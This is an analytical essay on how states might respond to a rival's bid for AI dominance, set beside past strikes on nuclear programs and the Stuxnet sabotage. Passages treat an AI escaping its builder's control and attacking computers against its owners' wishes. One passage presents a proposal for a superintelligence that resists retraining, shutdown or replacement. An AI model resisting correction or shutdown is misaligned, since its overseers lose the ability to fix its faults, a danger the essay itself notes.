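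AI could displace a country's economy without any hostile act. Forethought thinks that American superintelligence could leave the United States producing, for example, 99% of the world's output. Other countries might still become richer than they are today, but they could afford little defense against a state that much larger. Countries that sell work done at a computer, such as India with its software services, would probably lose customers first. Those with factories, mines and power stations should do better, because AI needs these to produce physical goods. A rough measure of a country's exposure would be the share of its exports that AI could replace.

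Forethought also describes a more hopeful case, in which AI companies capture little of the value they create and most of the businesses that profit from AI are outside the United States. If AI companies kept 20% of the gains and 60% of the rest went abroad, other countries would get 48% of the total. A government that expected this might not want anyone to stop the bid.

### The June 2026 suspension

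A country that relies on a foreign supplier for AI can also lose access quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use its two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable was the public version, released three days earlier, and Mythos was available only to selected organizations and was especially good at finding flaws in software. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* reports that the company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

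The government was concerned about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. Several accounts call the order the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026).

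About 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in energy, water, health and telecommunications systems, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The countries included France, Germany, Japan, India and Australia. Indian companies lost access days after getting it.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in France the following week. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports that the EU saw the order as proof that it needed "technological sovereignty", and that Canada's leader warned against relying on a few American companies. But the most valuable French AI company, Mistral, was worth only about a fortieth as much as Anthropic, so Europe couldn't replace the American models soon, and its leaders asked for access instead. Japan Today's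 *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that French president Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment. The leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, but reached no agreement at the summit.

The US government let more than 100 selected organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised in return to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

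The episode is strong evidence that the American government can cut off its allies within hours, but weaker evidence that it would do so to pressure them, because the order wasn't about any dispute with them and Americans lost the models too. The allies remain exposed. In September, the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers, until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason: "Because they're American companies." Britain regained early access in October, but its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that anyone reliant on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

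Close American allies may be the most exposed to this kind of harm, because they use American AI the most. One could measure a country's exposure by how many weeks its hospitals, banks and power companies could work normally without foreign models. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes some dependence as unavoidable and recommends that countries specialize in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share control with other countries, or use AI from several sources.

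### Existing territorial disputes

A state with a decisive lead in AI could use it to settle a dispute in its favor, perhaps by threats alone. China claims Taiwan, disputes its border with India, and disputes islands and reefs with Japan and the Philippines, so all four could worry about a Chinese bid for such a lead. An American bid could worry Denmark, because Trump has repeatedly said that the United States should own Greenland, a Danish territory.

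Distance matters again for territorial disputes, since most are between neighbors. The simplest measure of exposure is a count of a country's open disputes with the builder. A better one would also consider what keeps the builder from acting today. If it is mainly military risk, as is probably true for Taiwan, a large AI advantage could remove the country's main protection. The advantage might change less if the builder is held back by law, habit or an alliance.

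### If the builder loses control

The harms described so far arise when the builder keeps control of its AI. If it loses control, the builder and its allies are in as much danger as its rivals. A smaller accident, such as an AI system attacking computers against its owners' wishes, would do the most harm to the countries with the weakest defenses. But no country could expect to escape a complete loss of control, so the risk to each depends only on how likely it is.

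Let p be the chance that the builder keeps control of a successful system. H is what state i would lose in that case, and L is what any state would lose otherwise. The state's exposure is then

$$E_i = pH_i + (1-p)L$$

Suppose that the loss if the builder keeps control (H) is 100 for a rival and 10 for an ally, that the loss if it does not (L) is 200 for both, and that stopping the bid costs 100. If the builder has a 95% chance of keeping control, the rival's exposure is 105 and the ally's is 19.5, so only the rival would pay to stop the bid. If the chance is 50%, the figures are 150 and 105. Both would then gain by paying alone, but each would gain more if the other paid, so each has a reason to wait and exposure no longer identifies a single payer.

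With these numbers, the rival should be willing to pay regardless of its view on accidents. The ally should pay only if it puts the chance of losing control at 47% or more. If it thinks losing control would mean the end of its people, L might be 1,000, and a chance of about 9% would be enough. Two allies with the same interests could therefore behave very differently if their scientific advisers disagree.

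The builder makes a similar calculation. If it would gain 100 by succeeding and lose 200 by losing control, it should stop on its own once it thinks the chance of losing control is above a third. To persuade the builder to stop, perhaps by sharing test results, an ally would have to raise the builder's estimate above a third. If the builder still thinks the risk is 5%, the ally has to choose between stopping its own protector, at a loss to itself, and living with the danger.

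States other than the superpowers' rivals are also concerned about AI. In October 2026, twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). But signing a statement requires almost no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what they would give up to stop a rival's AI project.

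### Four states compared

The table assumes that the builder keeps control. If it doesn't, all four states lose everything.

| State | If an American bid succeeds | If a Chinese bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear rival of the builder | Very high for China, which could lose its deterrent and its power to resist American demands | Very high for the United States, for the same reasons and because it would lose its leading position |
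| US ally without frontier AI, such as Japan | Moderate. It keeps its protector but depends on it for AI and could not resist it | High. American protection would be worth less, and China disputes islands that Japan holds |
| Taiwan | Low to moderate. American success might protect it, but only if Washington still wanted to | Extreme. China claims the whole island and could take it with less risk |
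| Distant neutral, such as Uruguay | Moderate. It has no dispute to lose but little influence over how the United States treats it | Moderate, for the same reasons |

Taiwan is the most exposed to a Chinese AI project but among the least able to survive Chinese retaliation. Its leverage from chipmaking would work better against an American project, which it has less reason to stop.

Neutral states are also losing some of their freedom to work with both the US and China. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and, three weeks later, became a founding member of China's rival World AI Cooperation Organisation. The US State Department has warned that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica if they take a substantial part in competing initiatives. Kazakhstan borders China, but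 any country that buys AI from both superpowers could face the same choice, however distant it is.

### Whether the leader could reassure the others

A leading state could also lower other states' exposure by making itself less threatening. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. This restraint, as they call it, would not require the United States to stop building AI, and they argue that it would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely.

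The simplest method is a public promise of restraint. If the United States broke it, it would lose the trust of other countries and perhaps of its own voters. Patell and Guest identify two problems. The first, the power shift problem, is that a penalty that matters today might not matter to a state that dominates everyone. If breaking the promise meant a reputational loss of 40 but dominance was worth 500, an aggressive government would promise restraint now and break its word later. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government's aims can change, through an election or because power changes what leaders want. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

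A stronger method is to make the attack impossible or nearly impossible, whatever a later president wants. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, but they say some of the most effective mechanisms depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

Promises are more likely to prevent an attack when the rival is unsure about the danger. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can give one state lasting dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would get there, and a 40% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined chance of disaster is 6%. If China values its survival at 1,000 and a successful attack on the American project would mean a loss of 50, China should attack, because it expects to lose 60 otherwise. If American promises lowered the last probability from 40% to 20%, the expected loss would fall to 30 and China should hold back. American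 promises could therefore be enough even if China only half believed them.

But restraint does not make an accident less likely. In the earlier example with a 95% chance of control, the rival's exposure was 105, just enough to make it act. If restraint halved what the rival would lose to a controlled system, its exposure would fall to 57.5 and it would no longer act. The 5% chance of losing control would remain, and no state would be willing to act to remove it. Restraint therefore helps avoid war, but a country that mainly fears an accident might prefer the rival to stay frightened enough to try to stop the project.

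### Bargaining for access or shares

Forethought's plan for middle powers includes several specific bargains:

- They could build secure data centers for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models.
- They could buy shares in the companies, also in return for such guarantees.
- They could supply chips on condition that they could destroy American data centers if Washington withdrew their access.
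- They could demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack them or interfere with their sovereignty.

The June suspension is a reason to doubt the first two, since companies would make the guarantees but the government ordered the suspension. It applied to foreign nationals everywhere, so neither a data center in England nor part ownership of Anthropic would have helped. Shares might still compensate a country for economic displacement by giving it some of the profits. At Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion, a 5% stake would have cost about $48 billion, which a few large countries could afford but most could not.

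The power to destroy American data centers would address the underlying problem, which is that a dominant United States might no longer need its allies. But Washington would have to agree to this arrangement while it was still strong enough to refuse. Forethought thinks middle powers should bargain early because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

A superintelligence that refused to attack other countries would need to keep refusing even if Americans tried to retrain it, switch it off or replace it. Forethought admits that the United States would have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, and that checking that it had done so would be more like predicting the winner of a civil war than inspecting a machine. The handover would also seem to increase the danger from an accident, because nobody could correct any other faults in the system.

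*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries, so that no single government controls them. That would make allies less dependent on Washington, but it would also create more places where someone could build a dangerous system.

### Acting on the threat they believe in

A state could make any of these calculations even if the danger were not real. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give any state lasting dominance, but they expect that enough fear of such dominance could still lead a rival to attack. Researchers disagree widely about how likely an attack like this is, and Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end of the range.

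Private American companies can frighten foreign governments even if they have little to do with the US government. After DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, built a system that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as part of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote. The US government has begun calling all AI "super intelligence", which probably makes such mistakes more likely.

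An ally may instead underestimate the danger from an American project because it trusts the United States, which has protected it for decades. The June suspension may have made some allies less trusting, but losing a useful product for a few weeks is much less alarming than the prospect of conquest.

Governments also have reasons to misstate what they believe. A rival that wants other states to help stop an AI project has reason to emphasize the risk of an accident, which threatens everyone, even if it mainly fears being dominated. The state building the AI has reason to play down that risk, so neither side's public statements reliably show which states would help stop the project.

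## Israel's strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Governments' past actions are better evidence than their statements, and the closest precedent for stopping a rival's AI project is stopping a nuclear program. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq (1981), Syria (2007) and Iran (2025) to keep hostile governments from getting nuclear weapons. Each time, it first asked a more powerful country for help.

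### Osirak, June 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which the French called Osirak. Such a reactor can make plutonium, which can be used in nuclear weapons. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, quotes Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, calling the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". According to the Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), the reactor's purpose was to make bombs for use against Israel.

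Iran had at least as much to fear. It shared a long border with Iraq, which invaded it in September 1980. Within days, Iranian jets attacked the reactor site. Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* cites a CIA report that the jets hit only secondary buildings. Saudi Arabia, another neighbor, apparently felt differently, because it agreed to help pay for a new reactor after Israel destroyed this one.

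Israel asked France and the United States to halt Iraq's reactor project, but neither did. In April 1979, Israeli agents used explosives to damage the reactor's core while it was in a French port awaiting shipment to Iraq. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed the unfinished reactor. The attack lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. All the Israeli pilots returned.

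The United States had supplied the aircraft, but HuffPost UK's *Americans 'Stunned' By Israel's 1981 Attack On Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* reports that the US had no warning of the raid. It helped Iraq draft a condemnation of Israel at the UN Security Council and voted for it. It also withheld six F-16s that Israel was due to receive. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, suspended technical assistance to Israel.

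These penalties were mild, as Washington intended. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Osirak Air Raid* describes how President Reagan approved a strategy to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". The United States released the aircraft within a few months. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back at Israel.

The raid also harmed the United States, which had not chosen it and was not a free rider. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* quotes an American intelligence assessment from that July, which concluded that the attack "has hurt US interests", partly by dividing Washington from moderate Arab governments.

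### Whether the raid slowed Iraq down

The raid's value depends on how close the reactor would have brought Iraq to a bomb. Reiter collected several estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made each year. A weapon needs at least 5 kilograms, even with an advanced design that Iraq might not have mastered.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
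| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq's own scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

None of these figures account for anyone intervening, which Reiter thinks would have happened. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool, while French technicians were constantly at the site. It would also have used much more fuel than research did. France supplied the fuel and could have stopped sending it.

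If Reiter is right, France could have stopped Iraq's plutonium effort at little more cost than a lost contract. Such an embargo would have resembled the American chip controls, except that Iraq had only one supplier for this reactor, so no other seller could have undone it. But Israel would have had to trust France, which had just refused its request and in 1980 had sent Iraq about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as fuel.

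After the raid, Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and put him to work on a bomb. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so IAEA inspectors kept confirming that the reactor was gone while Iraqi scientists worked in secret on enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. Jafar estimated in 1990 that Iraq would have enough enriched uranium for one weapon by 1993 or 1994. Then Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the Gulf War, and UN inspectors dismantled the program.

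Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that Israel's attack on the reactor led Iraq to start a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Although the program was very inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later.

Reiter disagrees with her about when the weapons program began. He writes that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb, in which case the raid enlarged an existing program. However, his source for the order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist, and Reiter notes that others who knew the program accused Hamza of lying or exaggerating.

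Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defense of the raid the best available. Tamsett argues that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 because it had switched to uranium. Reiter replies that Tamsett puts the reactor's output at 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far above the other estimates. He adds that Iraq hadn't solved several weapon design problems by 1991, so it probably would have had no bomb by then even without the raid.

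The evidence that the raid made Saddam try harder to get a bomb is stronger than the evidence that it delayed him. But nobody can know what he would have done without it. His war with Iran, which lasted until 1988, gave him another reason to want a bomb, so he might have built a secret program anyway. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, uses the raid as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

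### Al-Kibar, September 2007

In early 2007, Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. They showed a nearly finished reactor of the type North Korea uses to make plutonium for weapons. Syria's other neighbors, including Turkey and Jordan, also had reason to worry about a Syrian bomb, as did the United States, which had more than 100,000 soldiers in neighboring Iraq.

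George W. Bush describes the American decision in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010). Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb the Syrian site. The CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because analysts could not find the other facilities needed to make a bomb. Bush told Olmert he couldn't justify attacking another country on that basis. He proposed to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it, with the threat of force in reserve. Olmert found the plan disturbing.

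Dick Cheney, the vice president, wanted the United States to bomb the Syrian reactor in 2007. In *In My Time* (2011), he recalls Bush asking his advisers whether anyone agreed with Cheney, and nobody raised a hand. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, explain in their memoirs why they were opposed. Four years earlier, the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, so another attack based on intelligence would have been hard to defend, a political problem that Israel did not have.

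Israel also had less time, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. Olmert had to act before Syria switched the reactor on. On the night of September 5, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed the building. According to Bush, Olmert had not asked for his approval, and Bush had not given it.

Israel did not acknowledge the strike until March 2018, when its armed forces released video of it and described the reactor as a threat to Israel and the whole region. Bush writes that he wanted to publicize the strike, and that Olmert asked him not to because public humiliation might force Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to retaliate. Assad denied that the building had been a reactor, had the site cleared, and did not respond militarily.

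The strike on Syria has the best claim to success of the three operations. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and nobody has produced evidence that Syria built another. By 2014, the jihadist group Islamic State controlled much of the surrounding province. Two differences from Iraq probably helped the strike succeed. Syria depended heavily on North Korea, whereas Iraq had thousands of people to put to work on a second attempt, and Assad could pretend that nothing important had happened.

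### Iran, June 2025

By June 2025, Iran was enriching uranium to 60% purity, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. But the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. As in Syria, the attackers had more evidence of material for a bomb than of a decision to build one.

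Iran's most protected enrichment plant, Fordow, lies deep under a mountain, and Israel had no conventional bomb that could reach it. The United States had a bomb of about 13.6 tonnes that could, and the B-2 bombers to carry it. In 2008, according to *The New York Times*, Israel asked the Bush administration for bunker-busting bombs to use against Iran, and Bush refused. In the spring of 2025, President Trump was negotiating with Iran and at first discouraged an Israeli attack.

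Israel attacked on June 13 anyway, two days before the next scheduled round of talks. The United States joined on June 22. The table's figures come from officials at the time, except for the number of American interceptors, which CNN reported.

| | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 12 days | One night |
| Main targets | Air defenses, missile launchers, military commanders, nuclear scientists, and parts of the Natanz and Isfahan nuclear sites | Fordow, the underground halls at Natanz, and Isfahan |
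| Force | About 200 aircraft in the first wave | Seven B-2s, which dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs, and more than two dozen cruise missiles |
| Retaliation | About 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones, which killed about 30 people | 14 missiles at an air base in Qatar, after a warning, with no deaths |
| Other costs | About 1% of a year's economic output, by the central bank governor's estimate | 100 to 150 interceptor missiles fired in Israel's defense |

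Iran's government counted more than 1,000 Iranian dead. The American interceptors cost about $13 million each, or $1.3 billion to $2 billion in total, which may be more than the United States spent on the bombing.

Israel's strikes on Iran reduced the burden of an American attack. Suppose that destroying Fordow was worth 60 to the United States, and that attacking without Israel's earlier strikes would have imposed a burden of 100. The United States would not attack. But if Israel had already broken Iran's air defenses and drawn most of the retaliation, the burden might fall to 30, and the United States should then join. This may explain why the United States refused to start such a campaign for years and then took part within nine days of Israel's first strike.

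By the same calculation, a threatened state has a reason to attack before it can destroy the whole target alone. Israel lacked the bunker-busting bombs needed to destroy Fordow, so it could expect only partial success by itself. The attack was worth more if Israel expected it to bring in the United States. This was a risk, because Trump could have declined, leaving Israel at war with Iran and Fordow intact.

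### What inspectors know about Iran's uranium

Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants. Trump called the program "obliterated". An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the program by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years.

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, but in November 2026 it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. In the previous three months, its inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

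Outside estimates are uncertain. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that 265 to 287 kilograms of the 60% material are under rubble at Isfahan, perhaps as much as 80 kilograms are at Fordow, and the rest is at Natanz. By the IAEA's measure, the Isfahan share alone would be enough for about six weapons. Most of the material is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach those at Isfahan through a narrow opening.

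Iran may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. It told the IAEA about a new plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

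Iran has become less willing to let inspectors in. On November 19, 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that no technical reason prevented the inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). Later that month, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, and that Iran had built underground sites because of the threat of attack (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

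Iran's situation partly resembles Iraq's after 1981, which is worrying. Iran has lost both its known enrichment plants and the inspectors who watched them, but nobody has shown that it is building a weapon. The effects of the June 2025 strikes are also hard to separate from those of the larger war that the United States and Israel began in February 2026. The two countries went to war again within eight months, and Trump gave the same reason, which suggests that neither government thought the first campaign had solved the problem.

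### What a delay is worth

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes on nuclear sites don't always achieve their aims, and that they can drive a program underground while giving the attacker a false sense of security. Defenders of strikes can answer that a delay is worthwhile even if the target eventually recovers, because in the meantime its government may change or lose a war, as Iraq's did.

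Whether a state would pay to stop a rival's project depends partly on how often it would have to repeat the strike. Suppose each strike costs 30 and delays the program by 18 months. Delaying it by 15 years would take ten strikes and cost 300. A state with 150 at stake would pay for one or two strikes but not all ten. The target may also hide its facilities better after each attack, which would make the next strike cost more.

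A short delay might matter more for an AI project than for a nuclear program. If the attacker's own AI project is only a few months behind, setting the rival back a year could put the attacker ahead. However, one shortcoming of the strikes on Iran would probably be worse in an AI case. The bombs wrecked the enrichment plants but may have left much of the uranium usable. An attack on data centers could likewise destroy the chips but leave copies of the trained model elsewhere, and a model is far easier to move than a uranium cylinder.

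### Exposure and the first mover

The three cases generally support the idea that the most threatened states act first. Iran, which Iraq had just invaded, attacked Osirak before Israel did. Fear explains why Iran attacked, but its raid did little damage. Israel's later strike succeeded because Israel had a better air force.

Physical distance explains much less. Israel attacked Iraq and Iran though it borders neither. Saudi Arabia borders Iraq, yet offered to help replace the reactor. The Gulf monarchies, which are much closer to Iran than Israel is, opposed attacking Iran. Walt's fourth factor, perceived intentions, fits better, because the governments in Baghdad and Tehran openly opposed Israel's existence.

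Israel probably has motives beyond fear for its survival. It is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, so unlike Saudi Arabia, it could threaten to retaliate against a nuclear attack. But if Iraq or Iran also had the bomb, Israel would lose its nuclear monopoly in the region and some of its freedom to use force there. Kroenig's account of why strong states oppose the spread of nuclear weapons predicts that Israel would care about this loss. Israel's neighbors don't share this benefit of stopping Iraq or Iran.

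Winning votes could be another motive. Israel held an election three weeks after the Osirak raid, and the prime minister, Menachem Begin, narrowly won. The Syrian strike is the best evidence against electoral motives as a general explanation. Olmert was very unpopular in 2007, but he kept quiet about the operation even though publicizing it would surely have helped him.

### Whether size decided the outcome

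A state's size mattered most when the target was hard to reach. Israel, whose economy is about a fiftieth the size of America's, destroyed Osirak in Iraq and al-Kibar in Syria with a handful of aircraft. Fordow in Iran needed bombers and bombs that only the United States had.

But the United States, despite its size, did not strike first in any of the three cases. Olson and Zeckhauser would expect the ally that values an outcome most in total to pay for most of it. If that ally had been the United States, they would expect it to have bombed al-Kibar when Olmert asked. Israel probably valued the reactor's destruction more, despite its much smaller economy. Bush may also have guessed that Israel would act if he didn't, which would have given him a reason to wait.

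The leading-power account fits these cases poorly. Washington condemned Israel's strike on Iraq in 1981, declined to act against Syria in 2007, and in 2025 joined a campaign against Iran that Israel had started. It did make it easier for Israel to act, by supplying aircraft, limiting punishment at the UN and shooting down Iranian missiles. An American president who wanted a rival's AI project stopped might prefer a similar role, if an ally were both frightened and capable enough to go first.

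### How far the Israeli cases generalize

Because Israel carried out all three strikes, they are not three independent tests of a theory. Since 1981, Israel has followed what Fields calls the "Begin Doctrine", a commitment to prevent its regional adversaries from getting nuclear weapons. It also has an excellent air force, a nuclear arsenal and a superpower that protects it. Few threatened states have even two of these. Taiwan is exposed to a Chinese AI bid but has no nuclear weapons.

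France, the United States and Saudi Arabia all had some reason to fear an Iraqi bomb, but none acted against the reactor. Fuhrmann's survey also includes several states that considered attacking a nuclear site but did not. This suggests that without a state like Israel, the most likely outcome is that nobody strikes.

None of the targets could retaliate as a great power could. Iraq was busy with another war, and Syria was weak and had an excuse to do nothing. Iran was the strongest of the three, and Israel lost about 30 lives and 1% of a year's output to its response, even with American help in shooting down missiles. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers, but none of the targets in their data yet had nuclear weapons, so the finding can't show how a government would behave if retaliation might destroy its own cities.

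## The American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

While President Bush was refusing Israel's requests for open strikes and bunker-busting bombs, the United States was secretly working with Israel to sabotage Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. They damaged its centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed, with a computer worm that security researchers later named Stuxnet. This is the best-documented case of a large state and a badly threatened one sharing the burden of enforcement, although neither government has confirmed its part.

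### Who did what

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) gives the fullest press account of the operation, code-named Olympic Games, and traces it to 2006, when Bush had few good ways to slow Iran's nuclear program. European allies disagreed about how much sanctions would hurt their own economies. After the false claims about Iraqi weapons, few governments would have believed an American accusation against Iran. Dick Cheney wanted Bush to consider air strikes, but the administration concluded in its reviews that strikes would inflame the region and might not work. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies for years, with little effect. Bush doubted that a cyberattack would do much better but approved it for lack of other options.

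The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, developed the worm with Unit 8200 of the Israeli military, whose skills rivaled the NSA's. Israel also had detailed intelligence about Natanz. When Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, it handed over centrifuges of the type Iran used. American weapons laboratories could therefore build a replica of the plant and practice breaking it, which made the operation cheaper.

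The first attacks, in 2008, were small. Bush urged Obama to continue them, and Obama did, approving each new step himself. In the summer of 2010, a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz and spread across the internet. American officials suspected that Israel had changed the code without telling them, and Vice President Biden complained that the Israelis "went too far". Sanger could not establish who had made the mistake. It seems that a state in a secret partnership may be unable to tell whether its partner is doing too little or too much.

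Sanger interviewed American, European and Israeli officials over 18 months, and none would let him use their names. Aanonsen (2025) warns in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* that the sources on the operation are opaque and selective. American officials also had reason to describe the operation as a success and to blame Israel for the worm's escape. Other evidence supports the claim of an attack. International inspectors' reports record the missing centrifuges, and Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that software had caused problems with a limited number of them. But the experts who analyzed the worm could not say who had written it. The damage is therefore fairly well established, but the account of who did what rests mostly on what unnamed officials told reporters.

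### What Iran lost

According to Sanger, the last in that series of attacks temporarily knocked out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges Iran had spinning in the summer of 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, which draws on the inspectors' reports, also puts the number at about 1,000, but gives this as just over a tenth of the machines installed. The shares differ because Iran had installed many machines it was not running.

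The dates are harder to reconcile. The Institute thinks Iran replaced the 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, at least several months before the attack that Sanger describes. Either Iran lost that many machines twice or one account has the wrong date. In November 2010, Iran's nuclear chief said the virus had arrived "one year and several months ago", which fits the earlier date better. The Institute adds that these centrifuges often broke without sabotage, though not usually in such numbers.

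Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing despite the sabotage, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of American military intervention. These figures don't show how much faster the stock would have grown without the Stuxnet worm. *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018) describes Stuxnet as "widely credited" with slowing Iran, but estimates of the delay range from several years to none.

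Among the skeptics, Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, compared the operation's costs and benefits for both sides in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). Another skeptic, Ivanka Barzashka, analyzed the enrichment data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) and found the evidence of any effect "circumstantial and inconclusive". The 2016 estimate below comes from The New York Times' *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*.

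| Who made the estimate | Delay to Iran's program |
|---|---|
| Early claims, as reported by the Cato Institute | 3 to 5 years |
| Obama administration, internally, as reported by Sanger | 18 months to 2 years |
| The New York Times, 2016 | About a year |
| Slayton | Less than 3 months |
| Barzashka | No visible setback, and possibly a net benefit to Iran |

A delay of some months seems more likely than one of two years. If 1,000 of 5,000 running centrifuges stood idle for a whole year, Iran would lose a fifth of a year's output, or about ten weeks, which is close to Slayton's figure. A delay of a year or more would require much more disruption than the broken machines alone caused. Sanger describes some of this further disruption. When a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, removed machines that had been working well and fired staff. But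 that kind of confusion ends when the target finds out what is happening, as Iran did in 2010.

Barzashka suggests that Iran came out ahead because it began to protect its plants better and because foreign governments relaxed, believing the program had suffered badly. She concedes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* that "perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate." It is plausible that Iran improved its protection, but doubtful that foreign governments relaxed, since economic sanctions on Iran grew much tougher in the years after the attack.

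### What the operation cost

In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran spent tens of millions defending against the worm and repairing the damage. This contradicts the usual belief that attacking computers is cheap and defending them is expensive. Breaking into a network is often cheap, but damaging particular machines in a particular building requires knowing how engineers run them, and much of that knowledge is not stored on any computer. Spies have to get it from people, and Slayton thinks this intelligence was the largest expense.

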